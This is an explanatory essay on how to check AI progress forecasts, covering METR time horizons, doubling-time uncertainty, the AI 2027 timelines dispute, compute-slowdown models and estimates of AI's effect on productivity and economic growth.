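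Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the discussion of Kwa's note on this figure, one reader assumed that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding was originally half of the job and researchers wasted no code, their code output could then at most double. The reported rise exceeds that limit, so either researchers have shifted towards work that needs a lot of code or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

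By the middle row's formula, eight times as much code means 2.3 times as much value. This fits Kwa's models, which all put the uplift from coding agents above 2. But those models assume that code is as concise and as good as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, which means only 1.7 times as much value.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured progress rather than the amount of code. It found that scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the broader conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,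 or AI that builds better AI.) The code count uses an earlier baseline period, so dividing 8 by 2 does not give a valid conversion rate between code and progress. But a forecast that AI research now moves eight times as fast because Anthropic merges eight times as much code has little support.

### Counting accepted work in human hours

Hours of human work are a better common unit than any of these counts, because they allow for differences in size and difficulty. Epoch AI used this unit to measure work on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would take an experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

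The three estimates are rough. For a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make a tool in one hour that would take 20 hours by hand, but the team would have spent at most 3 hours on it without AI. AI then saves the team at most 2 hours rather than 19.

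The rule for any throughput figure is therefore to convert it into accepted work, measured in the hours a competent person would need, and to subtract the human time spent on it:

net hours = hours a person would need for the accepted work − human hours spent choosing, instructing, checking and repairing

For work that nobody would have done by hand, the first term should be the most that the employer would have paid for it. Computing costs need a separate line. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, twice the cost of eight hours at the $150 hourly rate that METR used for NanoGPT contributors. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, though.

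In the memo's case, suppose the backlog is gone, 20 suitable tickets arrive each day, reviewers accept half of the agents' fixes, and each review takes half an hour. The accepted work is worth 40 hours and the reviews take 10, so the agents save 30 hours a day and do the work of about 4 engineers. If reviewers accept 90% and each review takes ten minutes, the agents do the work of between 8 and 9.

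## Checking the step from a measured level to a date

Counting only accepted work, and subtracting the time spent on review, leaves the memo's agents equal to between 4 and 9 engineers instead of 30. At the memo's doubling time of six months, they would match 480 engineers in 34 to 41 months instead of 24. The level has fallen by a factor of up to seven, yet the date has moved by less than a year and a half. This follows from the formula that turns a level into a date:

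date = today + D × log₂(threshold / level)

If the measured level is too high by a factor of f, the forecast date is too early by D × log₂ f, where D is the doubling time. That shift is the same however far away the threshold is. An error in D changes the whole wait by the same proportion, so it shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

METR's time horizons are a cleaner example than the memo's tickets. In early 2026 the longest horizon was about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, which is 3.8 doublings short of a common threshold, a work month of 167 hours. Those doublings would take 14 months at the recent pace on METR's software tasks, 3.6 months per doubling, and 27 months at METR's original long-run estimate of 7 months per doubling. Halving the starting level would add one doubling, or 3.6 months to the first wait and 7 to the second. Starting instead from the roughly 40 hours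 that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra in November leaves 2.1 doublings, or waits of 7 and 14 months. The two estimates of the doubling time, D, then give dates 7 months apart instead of 13, because fewer doublings remain.

In a single-experiment forecast, errors in the level and in the doubling time D usually occur together, because the forecaster calculates D from the measured level. In an earlier example, agents ran five trials and reported only the best, which moved the memo's forecast date about 11 months earlier. The inflated level accounts for less than two of those months. The rest comes from the estimated doubling time, which the same lucky trial shortened from 8 months to 6.

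### How uncertain the level is

METR's intervals from early 2026 show how large the error in a measured level can be. In a January note for METR, Kwa gives the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa adds, "I really have no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Later that month METR repeated the estimate with its enlarged task set and got 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

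At 3.6 months per doubling, the first interval for Opus 4.5 spans almost 13 months of growth, the second spans less than 8, and the interval for Opus 4.6 spans 13. The table shows how these widths affect the wait for a 167-hour horizon.

| Starting level for Opus 4.6 | Wait if D is 3.6 months | Wait if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower end) | 18 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours (estimate) | 14 months | 27 months |
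| 66 hours (upper end) | 5 months | 9 months |

The intervals widened because few tasks were left that the models could fail. METR calculates an interval by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each draw. Its task set at the time had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. For a strong model, the point where success falls to 50% depends on a few failures on the longest tasks. Some draws leave out most of those failures, and the fitted curve then reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. This also makes the interval lopsided. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end.

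A gently sloping curve makes the problem worse because it turns a given error in the success rate into a larger error in the estimated horizon. Suppose a model passes about half of 31 tasks of similar length. The standard error of its success rate is then 9 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, the value used earlier for illustration, an error of 9 points changes the estimated horizon by a factor of 1.8, and an error of 18 points by a factor of 3.5.

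Tasks far from the horizon can also move it. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes but succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The post warns against drawing conclusions about AI timelines from just 14 samples.

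In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made the strongest models' estimated horizons too long. According to METR's methods note, the fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. Strong models have high success rates on nearly all the available tasks, and a curve that falls more gently from those rates reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. With a D of 3.6 months, a 20% cut delays a forecast date by about five weeks.

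The same note includes other reasonable analyses. The table lists some of them for Opus 4.6, with the delay each adds to any forecast that starts from that model's horizon.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Delay if D is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected analysis | 12 hours | None |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as a success | 9 hours | 1.5 months |
| A differently shaped success curve | As low as about 8 hours | About 2 months |
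| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours | 2.7 months |

In the second row, a better record on easy tasks counterintuitively lowers the horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on trivial tasks, so even a few failures flatten its slope and make it reach 50% at too long a task length. The last row depends mainly on a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

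The estimate stays between 5.3 and 66 hours under all of these choices, and according to METR's note, the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. A forecaster should therefore treat a horizon near the upper limit of what a test can measure as a rough lower bound, with the upper bound poorly known.

### How uncertain the doubling time is

In its January update, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161. Over 3.8 doublings, that interval gives a wait of 13 to 20 months. The choice of starting year makes a bigger difference. The 89-day figure for the period since 2024 gives 11 months, and the 196-day figure for the period since 2019 gives 24. A statistical interval around one trend line doesn't include the uncertainty about which trend line to use.

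The choice of tasks also affects D. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would make the wait 21 months instead of 16. The new tasks made the trend line steeper because they lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Release dates can also distort the growth rate. METR plots each model by its public release date, but developers finish models some time earlier. Suppose a developer finishes two models 24 months apart, then releases the first after 7 months and the second after 1 month. The releases are 18 months apart, so growth looks a third faster than it was. If developers start holding models back for longer, growth looks slower than it was.

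### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

The formula treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's usual method assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The two statisticians replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, which could take any shape as long as it never fell:

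log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a is the system's ability and b is a slope that all systems share. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ in how hard they are for AI.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a tenfold rise in the horizon takes much less improvement within that range than above it. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by predicting results on task families left out of the fitting. Their versions had lower average errors than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the reduction in error came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the finding barely changes the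 estimates of current levels.

It does change what D means. If the difficulty curve has stretches of different steepness, then:

D = difficulty added by each doubling of task length / ability gained per month

If ability rises steadily at a pace that gives a D of 3.6 months on the straight part of the curve, the same pace would give a D of 1.8 months where difficulty rises half as steeply and 7.2 months where it rises twice as steeply. Nguyen and Fithian have data only up to 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. A forecast that runs from 12 hours to 167 therefore has to make an assumption about tasks longer than 30 hours, which their data don't cover.

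They do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost coincided with METR's published horizons, and matched them more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures task length in hours. This is reassuring for anyone using the chart's trend, but less so for anyone reading a point on it as a literal task length.

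Hours are at least a unit that exists outside the test. Most benchmark scores have no such unit, and critics object to drawing trends through them at all. A score is the share of tasks a model gets right, so the distance between two scores depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the designers happened to include. Suppose that a model's ability rises by one step a month, and that two benchmarks of 100 tasks each cover the same four steps:

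| | Tasks at each step | Score after each month |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 10%, 50%, 90%, 100% |
| Benchmark B | 40, 10, 10, 40 | 40%, 50%, 60%, 100% |

Progress appears to rise quickly and then stall on benchmark A, but to rise slowly and then jump on benchmark B. Either benchmark would rank the four versions of the model correctly, but neither curve is evidence that progress sped up or slowed down, and extending either one to a date would be meaningless. The formula fails on percentages because a score above 50% cannot double.

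The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. But treating its steps as equal still assumes that scores rise along the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark. A different curve would leave the order of the models much the same but change the distances between them. A bend in the index can therefore come from the benchmarks as well as the models.

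Even with a real unit, the forecaster has to choose whether to measure distance as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the longest horizon grows from 6 hours to 12 in four months. It will reach 167 hours in more than eight years if it keeps gaining 6 hours every four months, but in 15 months if it keeps doubling every four months. The forecaster can't tell from two measurements which pattern will hold. A long record can help, and METR reports that an exponential fitted its data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line.

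### Which curve to extend

METR's comparison also favoured the exponential over a hyperbola, which grows faster than exponentially. The comparison could not rule out a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. METR rejects this kind of fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

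One way to compare the options is to let each doubling take r times as long as the one before. The wait for n doublings is then:

wait = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r equals 1, the wait is D × n. Every curve in the table starts at 12 hours, with a first doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Curve | Wait for one work month (167 hours) | Wait for ten work years (about 20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
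| Each doubling takes 20% less time | 10 months | 16 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 12 months | 24 months |
| Exponential | 14 months | 39 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 16 months | 64 months |
| Each doubling takes 20% more time | 18 months | 109 months |
| Levels off at 200 hours | 23 months | Never |

For the nearer threshold, all but the last curve give dates within eight months of one another. The date for the distant threshold depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Forecasters should therefore focus on estimating the level and D when the threshold is near, and on justifying their choice of curve when it is distant.

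### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The best-known argument of this kind is about the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built it to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It assigned about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized both the choice of curve and the evidence for it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

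When each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes a finite time, D/(1 − r), which is 45 months with these numbers. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whatever the starting level or threshold. When a Reddit user changed the starting level from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

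As titotal accepts, a curve can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years, so the dispute is mostly about the reasons for choosing it. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that longer tasks demand fewer and fewer new skills, so going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Both steps are roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.5, so their guess matches the 10% figure. For language models, titotal finds the reverse more plausible, because they learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short jobs than of year-long ones.

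Another argument is that an AI system with fully general ability should have no limit on task length, so its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa calls this a good argument in a note for METR. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned it without fully endorsing it. They noted that a horizon stays finite as long as success becomes less likely on longer tasks, as it does for people. Titotal objects that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that would take a person infinite time. Even if the argument is right, it gives no value for r.

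The model also included a speed-up of AI research by AI, even in the exponential version. titotal ran the equations backwards and found that they implied AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms 3–30% faster. Running a model backwards takes little work, and a forecaster can use this test on any formula that includes a speed-up.

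Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted parts of it. He agreed to drop an argument based on shrinking release delays, which in fact pointed towards slower growth, and conceded that a widely shared graph did not represent the model, but he still disagreed on method. The team also defended itself by pointing to a second model that it preferred, which uses the time-horizon curve for only part of the forecast and then adds separate estimates for the remaining obstacles. Titotal considers those estimates guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, with no data to check them against.

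Lifland's mid-2025 revision treated the 10% figure as uncertain and moved the preferred model's median date to 2030. The forecast remained sensitive in later versions. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that changing the one parameter that controls how fast doublings speed up can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that little data exists on that parameter. The group has published newer dates since, most recently in November 2026.

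titotal drew six curves through METR's 80% horizons, each with a rationale for which points to trust, to show how little the data constrained the choice of curve. The table shows when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, ignoring early models | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
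| The *AI 2027* curve with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all points | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The critic endorses none of these curves, and some fit only if the forecaster has a reason to discard part of the data. The two fastest have since failed, because the 80% horizon of GPT-6 Astra is probably between 4 and 10 hours, by the conversion used earlier, far below the threshold of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours. METR's long-run exponential looks too slow, because it would have put the 80% horizon at about 2 hours by now. The remaining three are still possible, with dates ranging from mid-2027 to never.

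### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

A curve fitted to past horizons doesn't show what caused the growth. One possible cause is computing power, which grew exponentially over the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would follow if computing power were the main cause.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on the computing power used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and further improvements may become harder to find. After a short adjustment, the algorithms' growth rate settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing power for experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then:

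growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here c is a constant that the researchers estimated from OpenAI's 2018–2025 record. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and D doubles.

To test the model, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the computing power changes. The time horizon rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within each group of results. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

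They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033 and delays one at 80% success by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, so more of the wait falls in the slow period. The same effect appears in the 12-hour example. If D is 3.6 months for the first year and 7.2 months after that, the wait for 167 hours rises only from 14 months to 15, but the wait for ten work years rises from 39 months to 65.

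The model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without additional computing power. Anyone who expects one will reject the forecast, because the model assumes that research labour, human or AI, is never the constraint. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a separate input, halving the growth of computing power slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. However, if the shortfall among the largest models is real, the delays become longer.

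The projected dates have proved too late. The projection started from a seven-month doubling time, which would have put a 40-hour horizon no earlier than late 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached about that level in 2026. The proportional relationship could still hold, and it lets a forecaster replace a general worry that trends end with the specific question of how fast computing power will grow before the forecast date.

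### Choosing the threshold

The level, D and, to some extent, the curve are based on data, but the threshold is the forecaster's judgement about what a given level would mean. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting the same event from the same measurements, yet Lifland set the threshold at 10 years and Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. These thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, which shifts the forecast date by 23 months if D is 3.6 months and by 44 months if D is 7 months. Lifland chose the higher threshold because METR's tasks are simpler than real work in some ways, which is a sensible reason but does not determine a particular number.

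The date for a "one-month horizon" also depends on two smaller choices, the number of hours in a month and the success rate. A month of work is 167 hours, but a calendar month has about 730, and confusing them moves the date by almost 8 months at a D of 3.6. The success rate matters even more. In the earlier example, the 80% horizon was a tenth of the 50% horizon, so reaching one month at 80% would take a year longer than at 50%. Kwa's note for METR puts the required success rate at 98% or more for tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check.

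For very long tasks, even the meaning of the threshold is unclear. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job entirely alone. Kwa concludes that the question has no right answer, because METR's tasks at the time involved no exchanges with a person. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI can take over, since the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

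A forecaster can test a threshold by looking at a lower one that models have already passed. Opus 4.6 passed an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks in February 2026. In October, agents at OpenAI still finished only 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Someone who had assumed that companies could hand over a day's work at that horizon might have correctly predicted when models would reach it but been wrong about whether companies could then hand over the work.

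The memo's threshold has the same weakness. It assumes that agents match a department once they close as many tickets as 480 engineers would. If half of the engineers' time goes on work that never becomes a ticket, agents can't match the department by closing tickets alone, however many they close. The formula will still give a date for when they match it.

### The minimum that a dated forecast should state

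- The quantity, its unit and the success rate, for example "50% time horizon on METR's software tasks, in working hours".
- The current level, with an interval and the date of the measurement. If the test has few tasks left that the model fails, the forecast should mention it.
- The doubling time, the period it comes from and the number of systems behind it. A second value from a different period shows how much the choice matters.
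- The curve, and the reason for choosing it. For a distant threshold, the forecast should also give the date under at least one slower curve.
- What has to continue for the growth to continue, such as the expansion of computing power.
- The threshold, the event it stands for and the evidence that connects the two.
- The date as a range, with a separate probability that the quantity never reaches the threshold.
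- A value to check along the way. From 12 hours in February 2026, a D of 7 months implies 29 hours by November, and a D of 3.6 months implies 68. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours on a partly new set of tasks, lies between them and somewhat nearer to the slower rate.

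## Checking the step from task gains to economic growth

The memo does not cover what the agents would mean for the economy, so readers have to work that out themselves. Intuition is unreliable for this, because even a huge saving on one task is small compared with the rest of the economy.

Economists usually make this step with Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose that an activity accounts for 3% of what an economy spends, and its cost falls by 10%. The economy can then produce about 0.3% more with the same people and machines. For AI, the rule becomes:

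productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × share of those profitable to automate × cost saving on each

Both shares weight tasks by cost. To apply the formula to the memo, suppose software engineers' pay equals 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. If tickets take up half the engineers' time, the affected share is 1%. If every ticket is profitable to automate and agents halve its cost, the gain is 0.01 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

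That gain happens once. If companies take five years to adopt the agents, annual growth is 0.1 percentage points higher for five years and then returns to its old rate. A forecaster who reports 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year counts the same gain every year.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this formula to the United States. The economist first circulated the calculation in 2024. It starts from ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, which put the affected share at 19.9%. The share profitable to automate within ten years, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. Experiments suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving on each is about 14.4%. The result is:

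0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used, would therefore rise by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and later gains would have to come from harder ones. With the extra investment AI would attract, GDP would rise by roughly 1% to 1.5% over the decade.

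Three experiments were available for estimating the cost saving. In the coding experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals 20-to-30-minute writing tasks, such as press releases and reports. Access to ChatGPT cut the time by 40%, and graders rated the results higher.

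Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer service agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 14% more problems per hour. New staff gained far more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing.

Acemoglu's 27% is the average of the writing and customer service results. It excludes the coding exercise, which was the least typical of ordinary work because it involved writing one small program from scratch, with automated tests to show when it was finished. The two results in the average measure slightly different things. The customer service figure is a 14% increase in problems resolved per hour, which is equivalent to spending 12% less time on each problem. Using 12% instead would lower the average only to 26%.

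The choice of experiment matters much more, as does the share of tasks that companies find profitable to automate.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| Customer service result only | 0.3% |
| Average of all three experiments | 0.9% |
| Coding result only | 1.4% |
| Acemoglu's, but every affected task is profitable to automate | 2.9% |
| Coding result, and every affected task is profitable to automate | 5.9% |

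Choosing a different experiment can change the growth estimate fourfold. But even the highest estimate in the table is only about 0.6% of extra growth a year, so none of these experiments leads to a forecast of explosive growth.

### When a trial makes the forecast too low

The main objection to the estimate is that it assumes AI will remain only as capable as the three tools tested, which date from between 2020 and early 2023. A trial can only measure the AI available at the time, so a forecast for the next decade based on it may be far too low. Using the result of METR's early-2025 developer trial would even have made the saving in the formula negative, although METR's follow-up months later pointed towards a time saving.

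The estimate allows for some progress, because the ratings of affected tasks included software that developers had yet to build around the models. Doubling the 27% saving alone would raise the ten-year gain only to 1.3%, but better AI is unlikely to change just one input. It can also do more tasks and make more of them worth automating. Doubling all three inputs would multiply the gain by eight, to 5.3%.

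*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to how much the estimate leaves out. Acemoglu's paper describes four ways AI can raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping workers with the tasks they keep, improving what machines already do, and creating new tasks. The headline figure includes only the first two, and it also leaves out any gains from faster scientific discovery.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, keeps the formula but lets its inputs grow until 2030. It replaces the share profitable to automate with the share of each task that people actually do with AI, and multiplies by 0.6, labour's share of income. It measures the cost saving as a log gain, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old cost to the new one. The table shows the paper's three scenarios, with the productivity gain calculated from the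 formula.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected | Share of those done with AI | Log gain on each (as a cost saving) | Productivity gain | GDP gain in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (26%) | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (36%) | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (55%) | 14.4% | 32% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also invest in the machines that take over the work. The scenarios are illustrations, and the economists attach no probabilities to them.

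The modest scenario's cost saving of 26% is almost the same as Acemoglu's average, and the extreme scenario's 55% is almost the same as the result of the coding experiment. The productivity gain is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario. The larger saving on each task accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the larger share of tasks done with AI accounts for the remaining factor of 7.5. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives that share as 4% in the modest scenario and nearly a third in the extreme one. A trial of individuals measures the saving on each task but provides no information about the share of tasks done with AI.

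### An estimate from 100,000 conversations

Estimates of the time saved on each task can also come from an AI system. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations with the company's model Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. By its estimates, the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the average time saving was 80%.

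The researchers matched the conversations to the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation, and Claude estimated how much of their time workers spend on each task. The researchers weighted the savings by time and pay, and counted tasks missing from the sample as having no gain. They assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years and that the AI would stay at its 2025 level. On these assumptions, labour productivity, or output per hour of work, would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, which would double its growth rate since 2019. The equivalent for TFP is 1.1% a year.

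Anthropic's estimate is about 16 times Acemoglu's. If every affected task had the average saving of 80%, the estimate would imply that AI speeds up about 11% of paid work, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%, which explains a factor of 2.4. Anthropic also uses a saving per task that is three times as large and converts it to a log gain, which doubles its effect from 0.8 to 1.61. These two choices account for most of the remaining factor of about 7. A log gain is appropriate if people do much more of a task when it takes less time. If they do not, the true contribution is closer to 0.8.

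So the result depends heavily on Claude's estimate of its own usefulness. The researchers tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI against 1,000 software tickets with recorded times. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, not far below the 0.50 that developers achieved with much more information. But Claude tended to overestimate, and the test did not cover how long people take with AI.

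That time is hard to see in a conversation because users often check and edit the result afterwards. An 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes. If the user spends another 20 minutes checking, the saving falls to 58%. If the saving were 58% on every task, the growth estimate would fall from 1.8% a year to slightly under 1%. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, but the method applies the savings to every instance of those tasks in the economy.

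Failed tasks also lower the estimate. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Anthropic later accounted for Claude's reliability and reduced the estimate to about 1.0 percentage point a year. The estimate would fall by that much if 56% of attempts succeeded and the rest saved no time. But failures can also add time. If users had to redo the other 44% by hand, the average task would take 58 minutes, and the estimate would fall to about 0.5 points.

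All of these corrections lower the figure, but it also assumes that AI will not improve for ten years, and dropping that assumption would raise it. Anthropic suggests that the estimate could be a rough lower bound as models improve, and does not present it as a prediction.

### What trials of individuals miss

People in a trial get the tool on the first day, but adoption across an economy takes years. At Anthropic's figure of 1.8% a year, output would be about 20% higher after ten years. The same total gain would add 0.9% a year if adoption took 20 years, and 3.6% a year if it took five.

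Adoption figures are easy to misread as the share of work done with AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that 56.1% of businesses were paying for AI in August, up only 0.4 points in a month, according to the payments company Ramp. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from mid-2026 values in which AI affects 14% of tasks and is used for 10% of those, so it takes part in only 1.4% of the economy's work.

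This helps explain why the effects have been hard to find. Princeton (2026) summarises a survey of 6,000 executives by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors. About 70% of the firms used AI, but it had little impact on productivity or employment over three years. The executives who used AI used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three years.

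In Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson argues that the effect has begun to appear. He estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. He thinks companies have been investing in changes that take time to raise productivity and are now starting to see the benefits. He cautions that several more periods of such growth are needed to confirm a trend. The substantial scenario for mid-2026 uses a log gain of 0.35. With that gain, if AI takes part in 1.4% of work, it has so far raised labour productivity by a total of about 0.5%. Growth in 2025 alone was 1.3 points above the decade's average, so either most of the extra growth had other causes or these inputs are too low.

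Prices also change as AI spreads. When a task becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of it but often spend less on it in total. Work that AI can't do then takes up a growing share of spending and limits the overall gain, which is Amdahl's law at the scale of an economy. If AI made a fifth of the economy's work ten times cheaper and people kept spending a fifth of their money on it, output would rise by 58%. Korinek and colleagues assume a weaker response, in which halving the relative price of a task raises the quantity bought by about 40%. Output would then rise by 34%, and by at most 56% even if the work became free.

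A trial with a fixed list of tasks also cannot include work that does not exist yet. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse who checks how well an AI system decides which patients to treat first. New tasks like this keep people employed, but they take up some of the time that AI saves.

Reorganisation can make the eventual gain much larger than a trial suggests. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged their machines around the new source of power, which took decades. An accurate measurement of the first motors would have shown a small gain, and a forecast based on it would have badly underestimated electricity's eventual effect.

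Some gains to one company are losses to another. Suppose a company uses AI to write better sales messages and wins 100 customers, 80 of them from competitors. A trial inside the company would count 100 new customers, but only 20 of them are new to the economy as a whole. If the competitors then adopt the same tool, the company may lose most of the 80 again, and all the companies will be paying for AI.

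### The range of growth forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by several orders of magnitude. Some give the growth AI would add and others give total growth, so they need converting before comparison. Acemoglu's 0.07% a year is added growth, whereas the table shows total growth. The table also shows the size of the economy after 15 years at each rate, because Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend deciding how much richer people will be before working out the growth rate.

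| Annual growth | Size after 15 years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | Korinek and colleagues' path without AI |
| 2.5% | 1.4 times | Median forecast in a 2026 survey |
| About 4% | 1.8 times | Experts in the same survey, if AI progress is rapid |
| 4–5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times | Moll and Imas's "more reasonable baseline" for the next 10–15 years |
| 10–15% | 4 to 8 times | Dario Amodei, on what AI could bring |
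| 30% | 51 times | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on what the decade ahead could bring |
| 100% | About 33,000 times | Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, on the 2030s |

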